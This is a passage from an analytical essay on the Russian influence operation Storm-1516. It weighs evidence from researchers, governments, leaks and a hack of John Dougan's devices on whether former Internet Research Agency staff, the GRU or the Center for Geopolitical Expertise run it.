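*Writers of the Storm* makes its claim about organisations. Neither its abstract nor the passages that Defense One quotes mention former IRA employees. The Defense One reporter's own summary does mention the IRA, and describes it in the present tense as coordinating with the Foundation and the BRICS Journalist Association, although the IRA had closed more than a year earlier.

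Press reports in 2024 also credited Microsoft with the view that Storm-1516 was an "offshoot" of the IRA. This could mean that IRA staff moved to Storm-1516, or only that somebody took over a method, some accounts or a budget. The word does not appear in either of the reports on election interference that Microsoft published in April and September 2024. The September report, *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), does trace the staff of a different operation, a supposedly independent military blog called Rybar. It states that Rybar's leaders used to work for the Russian defence ministry and for Prigozhin's Patriot Media Group, and names one of them, Mikhail Zvinchuk. It also discusses Storm-1516 but makes no such statement about it.

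Others have been less careful. In *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*, gnidaproject, a team that follows the network, writes that Storm-1516 is "almost certainly" an offshoot of Lakhta, the name for Prigozhin's wider set of influence projects, but gives no argument for this. Nazari and colleagues write that the IRA "seems to have resurrected" as the Foundation. But the Foundation opened in 2021 and the IRA closed in 2023, so they existed side by side for two years. The Foundation could have taken in IRA staff after the closure, but it can't have begun as the agency's replacement.

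None of these writers names a former IRA employee who works on Storm-1516. Terada is the only person from the Foundation who appears in Clemson's 2023 report, and Linvill and Warren describe her as its head, not as a former IRA employee.

Clemson had better evidence about staff in 2022, when it attributed the pro-Putin accounts on Twitter and TikTok to the IRA. The online magazine Coffee or Die quoted Linvill as saying that the accounts showed "every indicator that we have" of the agency, and that it would be worse if they belonged to someone else, because he would have no idea who. The accounts dated from the same period, posted identical text and images, and were active during office hours. These patterns point to a workforce, and the 2023 report on DC Weekly contains no similar evidence.

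Even in 2022 the researchers could see less than Twitter could. Only the company had the login records behind each account, so its staff's doubts about outside attributions of Twitter accounts deserved a good deal of weight. Such doubts would count for less here, because much of the case against the Foundation concerns websites and staged videos, though X could still check who controls the accounts that spread both sets of stories. Racket News, a newsletter that obtained Clemson's emails through a public records request, describes Twitter as "not always as cooperative" with the university as federal agencies and the press were. It also complains that Clemson was too close to the government, which is a reason to examine the university's evidence carefully but doesn't make the evidence wrong.

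### The argument and its rivals

Put as premises, the case for former IRA staff runs as follows:

1. The people who run Storm-1516 belong to the same organisation as the Foundation.
2. The Foundation came from Prigozhin's organisation.
3. Therefore, former IRA staff run Storm-1516.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Prigozhin's organisation was much larger than the IRA and included Wagner and the Patriot Media Group. Somebody could have joined the Foundation in 2021 or 2024 without having worked at the IRA. The argument also needs the premise that the people at the Foundation who work on Storm-1516 used to work at the IRA, and nobody has published evidence for that. The first two premises do imply that a surviving part of Prigozhin's organisation takes part in Storm-1516, which is still an important finding.

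The first premise can also be challenged, because closely connected groups need not belong to the same organisation. The Foundation could have been a client that asked or paid DC Weekly's operator to run its reports. This would explain the republished report, but not why the Foundation's channels carried Storm-1516's stories.

The evidence better supports the reverse arrangement, in which the Foundation distributes stories that somebody else writes and pays for. According to press reports in 2024, Microsoft believed that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, directed Storm-1516 and that the Foundation amplified it. The hacked files described in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) confirm that the think tank financed Dougan. This arrangement could still be a "common structure" in Clemson's sense, but the Foundation's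 origins would then be evidence only about who spreads the stories, not who invents them.

Another possibility is that both used the same contractor. A production company in St Petersburg that cast and filmed their videos would explain the West African actors, and it might well employ former Prigozhin employees without either client knowing or caring. This would not explain the distribution as well.

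The obvious alternative explanation for the distribution is that the influencers work for anyone, and there is good evidence that some do. On 22 January 2026 the X accounts that usually spread Storm-1516's stories began promoting a video of a Russian Geran-2 drone apparently destroying a Ukrainian rocket launcher. gnidaproject traced it to "Stalin's Falcons", a brand whose online shop belongs to Alabuga, the company that makes most of Russia's drones. More advertisements for the brand followed in March and May. A marketing agency had also approached a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, saying that its client wanted to reach English speakers. The same X accounts have promoted material for Rybar and for Rostec, the state arms conglomerate. The team says it can't tell whether one central operation runs all of this or whether somebody who runs part of the network takes work from several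 customers.

If the network sells its services, sharing it with Storm-1516 doesn't prove that the Foundation belongs to Storm-1516, since a drone factory uses the network too. But these campaigns date from 2026, and the Clemson report from October 2024, so the network could have begun as the Foundation's own and started selling its services later.

Orders from above could also produce some of the similarities. In late August 2024, Storm-1516 and two other Russian operations began targeting Kamala Harris at about the same time, and Microsoft attributed the coordination to direction from the top of the Kremlin. Separate teams following the same orders would explain common targets and timing much better than common websites.

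Warren and colleagues reject accident and a mere correlation in aims, and the shared route and the casting together make a good case against both. But most of these other explanations remain possible, including a hired studio or an influencer with two customers. Distinguishing them from a single organisation requires inside evidence, such as payments, messages, or one person logging in to both sets of accounts. Without that, it would help to know whether the Foundation's channels regularly had Storm-1516's stories before anyone else did, and whether they carried work for other customers in 2023 and 2024.

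### The timing

Timing is the main reason to suspect a link to the IRA. The agency closed the summer Prigozhin died, and Storm-1516's first known story came out eight days after his death. Experienced propagandists were presumably looking for work when a new operation that needed them appeared.

But eight days is a short time to write a script, find a performer, film a witness and arrange for websites to publish the result, so some of the preparation for the first story probably took place while Prigozhin was alive. Viginum's count of Storm-1516 stories starts in July 2023, and if any of them are that early, his death can't have been the trigger. The closure of the IRA fits the dates better. But DC Weekly had been running since April 2021, and the forerunner of the Cartier story, set in Paris, was already circulating in December 2022, when the IRA was still open.

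Other operations besides Storm-1516 were active that summer. Microsoft (2023) observed widespread influence campaigns by Russian organisations with no connection to Prigozhin. With so many active, at least one was likely to release something new within days of the crash. The timing makes a move from the IRA somewhat more likely, but a rival that saw Prigozhin's people withdraw and took their place could have produced much the same timing.

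## What sanctions, intelligence reports and a hack add

The Clemson researchers worked from public websites, videos and posts. In October 2024, the month they published *Writers of the Storm*, *The Washington Post* reported on Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the version of the article in the *Sun Journal*, a newspaper in Maine, the documents show that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, gave Dougan money.

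gnidaproject, in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, summarises the details. The Post's reporters reviewed more than 150 documents, which record payments to Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022. The payer was Yuri Khoroshenky, whom some sources call Khoroshevsky. He often met Dougan and Valery Korovin, the director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE). Until the article appeared, gnidaproject's team had seriously doubted that Korovin or the CGE was involved.

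Readers can't examine the documents, and the intelligence service that obtained them has not explained how. Several governments have since accused the same people, and their agreement carries more weight if they had their own evidence.

### What governments have said

The United States imposed sanctions on the CGE and Korovin on 31 December 2024, according to a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. In a press release, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the Treasury said the CGE had used AI to create disinformation "at the direction of, and with financial support from, the GRU". It said the GRU's money helped pay for a server to run the AI, rent for the apartment that housed the server, and at least 100 websites. It also accused the CGE of manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate.

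A detail like the rent suggests that American officials had a source close to the operation, but the press release contains no documents. It also doesn't name Storm-1516, Dougan or the Foundation, so readers have to make the connection from its description of the websites, which closely fits CopyCop. The Treasury says that some of the money went to "U.S.-based facilitators". In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject takes this to mean Dougan, but the phrase fits him badly because he lives in Russia.

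France published a much fuller case on 6 May 2025. Viginum, part of the French defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), analysed 77 operations up to March 2025. In their summary, the analysts say they confirmed the involvement of Dougan and of members of the circles around Prigozhin and Alexander Dugin, the ultranationalist thinker who co-founded the CGE. In the chapter headings, they call Dougan's involvement "avérée" (proven) but are more cautious about the rest, describing Storm-1516's relation to the two circles as "proximity" and coordination by a Russian intelligence service as a possibility.

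Viginum lists links between Storm-1516 and Prigozhin's network, including the Foundation, the BRICS Journalist Association and Lakhta. This supports the Clemson argument, although members of Prigozhin's circle could take part in Storm-1516 without the Foundation and the operation forming a "common structure". Viginum also drew partly on published research, so some of its agreement with Clemson may be repetition. It obtained further information about Khoroshenky but called him only a "potential" officer of Unit 29155, the GRU unit that handles sabotage and political influence operations. The French Foreign Ministry was less cautious, describing Storm-1516 as "created by Russia" in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued the same day.

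Viginum's report dates the first operation to August 2023, so the July date in the Clemson team's later study may only mark the start of the period they examined. That first story claimed that Zelenskyy's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian resort. A follow-up in December accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering the journalist who had reported it. The journalist did not exist, but Egypt's interior ministry still issued a denial.

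The EU sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025 (The Moscow Times, 2025). The statement of reasons, on the legal database EUR-Lex, is mostly second-hand. It describes Dougan as "publicly accused" of operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516, and cites reports by Western authorities and investigators for his links to the GRU and the CGE. The EU has also sanctioned the Foundation, according to Meduza's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

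Germany summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025 over interference in that year's federal election. According to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a digest of reporting by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, the government attributed the campaign to the CGE, relying on analyses by its own domestic and foreign intelligence services. Germany's attribution looks more independent than the EU's statement, but nobody has named the European service that obtained the Post's documents, and it could be one of these German services.

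In Bloomberg's April 2026 investigation, Ukrainian intelligence officials say that Unit 29155 paid for the operation's servers and AI tools, and that Khoroshenky coordinates Storm-1516. Ukraine is the operation's main target, so its intelligence services have good reason to investigate but also some reason to overstate their findings. In its summary, Meduza also reports that the group is "believed" to include former employees of Prigozhin's troll factory and that the Foundation "may" produce its content, but gives no evidence for either claim.

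### The messages from the Presidential Administration

Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of Putin's Presidential Administration, directs Russia's information war against the West. A leak from the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger, provides some evidence of involvement at that level.

The leak includes chats that gnidaproject thinks came from the account of Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Administration who coordinates propaganda for foreign audiences. Zakharova shared two reports with a correspondent who used the name "Edward Bernays", after the public relations pioneer. One was about a campaign over a mansion in Marseille that supposedly belonged to Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and the other was about corruption allegations against Zelenskyy. gnidaproject had already attributed both campaigns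 to Storm-1516.

The reports cover 17 to 19 "counterparties" whose posts drew millions of views, with special attention to how far fact checks spread. gnidaproject says the Storm-1516 team "certainly" wrote the reports. That is likely, since an outsider would have trouble telling a counterparty from an ordinary user, but another of the Administration's contractors might also have known which users were counterparties. If the messages are genuine, Zakharova at least received the operation's results. She could also have supervised it or coordinated it with other projects.

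The evidence that "Bernays" worked for the GRU is indirect. The two discussed sabotage in Western countries, and the leak includes a report on an operation that left pigs' heads near mosques in Paris. "Bernays" also sent Zakharova a plan to disrupt the 2025 Internet Governance Forum in Norway, which Russia had wanted to host. The plan proposed stories about excluded delegates and a lack of accommodation, but when Storm-1516 attacked the forum that June, it used a story about pollution in a nearby river. The way the reports were shared also somewhat weakens the idea that the GRU ran Storm-1516 through "Bernays", because one would then expect "Bernays" to send the results to Zakharova, but she was the one sharing them. gnidaproject considers the GRU's exact role unclear.

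### The hack of Dougan's devices

On 10 November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. CORRECTIV and The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, had seen it in advance. The data contains chats, emails, documents, photographs and browser data, along with a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to fill websites with AI articles.

According to Bernhard (2026), in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront*, an anonymous source provided the material as a reconstructed desktop and said it was incomplete. CORRECTIV's reporters made spot checks and compared the files with other data where they could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the files. These checks make it unlikely that somebody forged the whole collection, but one genuine email doesn't prove that a payment receipt is genuine, and whoever reconstructed the desktop could have left things out or changed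 them.

Some of the contents also fit what researchers had found independently. According to the files, Dougan was involved with the CGE from 2021, when it was planning a new foundation, probably the Fidel Castro Foundation, and wanted him to look after the website and video streams. gnidaproject had already found that Dougan seemed to run that foundation's website and had attended its launch party with Korovin in 2021. According to Faktenfackel, one of Dougan's slides dates the launch of 181 websites to May 2024, which roughly fits the burst of registrations Recorded Future saw that month. Dougan told CORRECTIV that he works for the CGE as an "adviser".

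The match with the Post's documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because their main contents had been public for two years and a forger could have copied them. The hackers and the intelligence service may also have had the same source. Dougan's private reaction to the article is more persuasive. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that he sent the article to all his friends and praised the photograph. He became convinced that Mike Jones, a former British soldier and close friend, had leaked the information, and he considered suing him. If the chats are genuine, Dougan apparently believed that the Post had obtained real information about him.

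Besides confirming the CGE's funding, the files document individual payments. Hock reports that Khoroshenky regularly sent proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. On 24 August 2022, for example, Khoroshenky announced a transfer, and a receipt followed for 108,000 rubles (less than €2,000) "for August and the equipment". By 2025 Dougan was complaining about a budget of around $3,000 a month, very little for an operation that governments on two continents were sanctioning.

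Dougan denies receiving money to run DC Weekly and says he never took money from anyone named Yuri. Faktenfackel notes that this does not rule out payments from the CGE itself or through someone else.

On 19 May 2022 Khoroshenky also asked Dougan to post two links on Telegram about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, the subject of a conspiracy theory that Lyndell says Unit 29155 had promoted since 2018. Dougan did so immediately. One link led to a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. The exchange is direct evidence that somebody at the CGE used Dougan to spread propaganda, though it predates Storm-1516's first story by 15 months.

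Khoroshenky's membership of the GRU is less certain. Lyndell calls him a Unit 29155 officer working under cover as the CGE's deputy director. The programme of a Moscow conference in October 2022 lists him in that post, but in the recordings gnidaproject could find only his name card, on the table between Korovin and another colleague. The hacked files strengthen the case that Khoroshenky paid Dougan but add little evidence that he belonged to the GRU, a claim CORRECTIV took from the Post's earlier report.

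Dougan may have been in touch with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, as well as the GRU. In November 2024, a contact saved as "Vlad FSB" suggested working on Germany, France, Poland and Britain, and mentioned that Germany would soon hold an election. The Insider identifies the contact as Vladislav Yevsyukov, an FSB employee. But CORRECTIV found no concrete evidence in the files that Dougan took part in the campaign against that election. His program had filled more than 40 websites, including some in French, Ukrainian and Swahili, but none in German.

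### Payments that began before Prigozhin's fall

The earliest payments came in April 2022, fourteen months before Prigozhin's mutiny. The IRA was still open then, and Prigozhin had his own trolls, news sites and money. Since someone other than Prigozhin was already paying the network's website operator, the network probably did not grow entirely out of the IRA after his fall. Dougan had started working for the CGE even earlier, in 2021, the year DC Weekly relaunched.

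A narrower version of the theory could still be true, in which people who left the IRA in the summer of 2023 supplied stories to sites that somebody else had already paid for. In 2022 DC Weekly was still mostly copying other sites' articles, and the first of the twelve invented stories Clemson identified appeared there only in August 2023. The receipts therefore show how long the websites had existed and been funded, but not when the team that made the videos started.

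Alexei Kiristaev, a colleague and Moscow friend of Dougan's who helped with his residence permit in 2022, wrote for the Prigozhin news site RIA FAN under the name Igor Lukyanov. He also represented the site at a shooting contest for journalists. According to gnidaproject, Kiristaev's "investigations" of Russian opposition figures are very similar in style to the Foundation's. But writing for RIA FAN is not the same as working at the IRA, and Kiristaev was already working alongside Dougan at a conference with Korovin in October 2021. His career shows that people could move between Prigozhin's and Dugin's circles, or belong to both, well before the IRA closed.

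### Who does what

The table separates the roles that phrases like "GRU operation" tend to combine.

| Role | Named party | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | GRU, through Unit 29155 | U.S. Treasury; Ukrainian intelligence, in Meduza | Fairly strong, but the underlying documents are mostly secret |
| Sponsor | Presidential Administration | gnidaproject | Moderate for oversight, weak for daily control |
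| Funder | CGE, with Khoroshenky sending proof of payment | Hock | Strong for Dougan's websites in 2022 and 2023; no evidence on who paid for the videos |
| Site operator | Dougan | Linvill and Warren; Recorded Future; SGDSN | Very strong until late 2024, weaker afterwards |
| Story producer | The Foundation, perhaps with former IRA staff | Warren and colleagues; Meduza | Moderate for some role, weak for former IRA staff |
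| Story producer | CGE | U.S. Treasury | An official accusation without published documents |
| Distributors | Channels shared with the Foundation, and paid influencers | Warren and colleagues; gnidaproject | Strong for the shared channels; less clear who pays |

The entry for Dougan changes over time because gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he ran the websites from 2025 on. The team thinks he still helps with content, because it recognised his voice in the narration of one campaign. Recorded Future still linked the network's new sites and AI models to him in 2025.

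Storm-1516 could be both a GRU operation and the work of former IRA staff, with the GRU as sponsor and the former staff making the stories. Khoroshenky could have paid for the websites while a team at the Foundation wrote scripts and filmed witnesses. A state agency that wanted experienced propagandists in the summer of 2023 would have had good reason to hire Prigozhin's former staff.

The two descriptions conflict when people use either to explain the whole network. Former IRA staff can't have built all of it after 2023, because Dougan's websites and their funding already existed. And if the CGE makes the videos itself, as the Treasury says it did in at least one case, the stories don't have to come from former IRA staff, and the Foundation could be just another distributor. The descriptions also conflict over who gives the orders. The Foundation may choose its own stories and accept GRU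 money, or it may film whatever Khoroshenky requests. The evidence about its shared channels fits both.

### Activity in 2026

Storm-1516's output grew fast in early 2026, so neither exposure nor sanctions appear to have reduced it. Meduza reports several dozen items aimed at Hungary, where Viktor Orbán lost the parliamentary election, and more than 25 aimed at Armenia ahead of its vote in June. The operation also targeted state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, according to Hock, and Bloomberg expected it to step up its work before the US midterms in November. Output might have grown even faster without sanctions, but freezing assets in the West does little to stop a ruble transfer to a Moscow bank account. Exposure may have had more effect on the operators' methods. According to gnidaproject, since 2025 they have usually set up a throwaway website for each story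 and reserved large networks for major campaigns. Their distributors have had less need to adapt. X banned Johnny Midnight, an account with over 630,000 followers that had posted almost 60 of the stories, after Bloomberg asked about it, but reinstated the account a week later.
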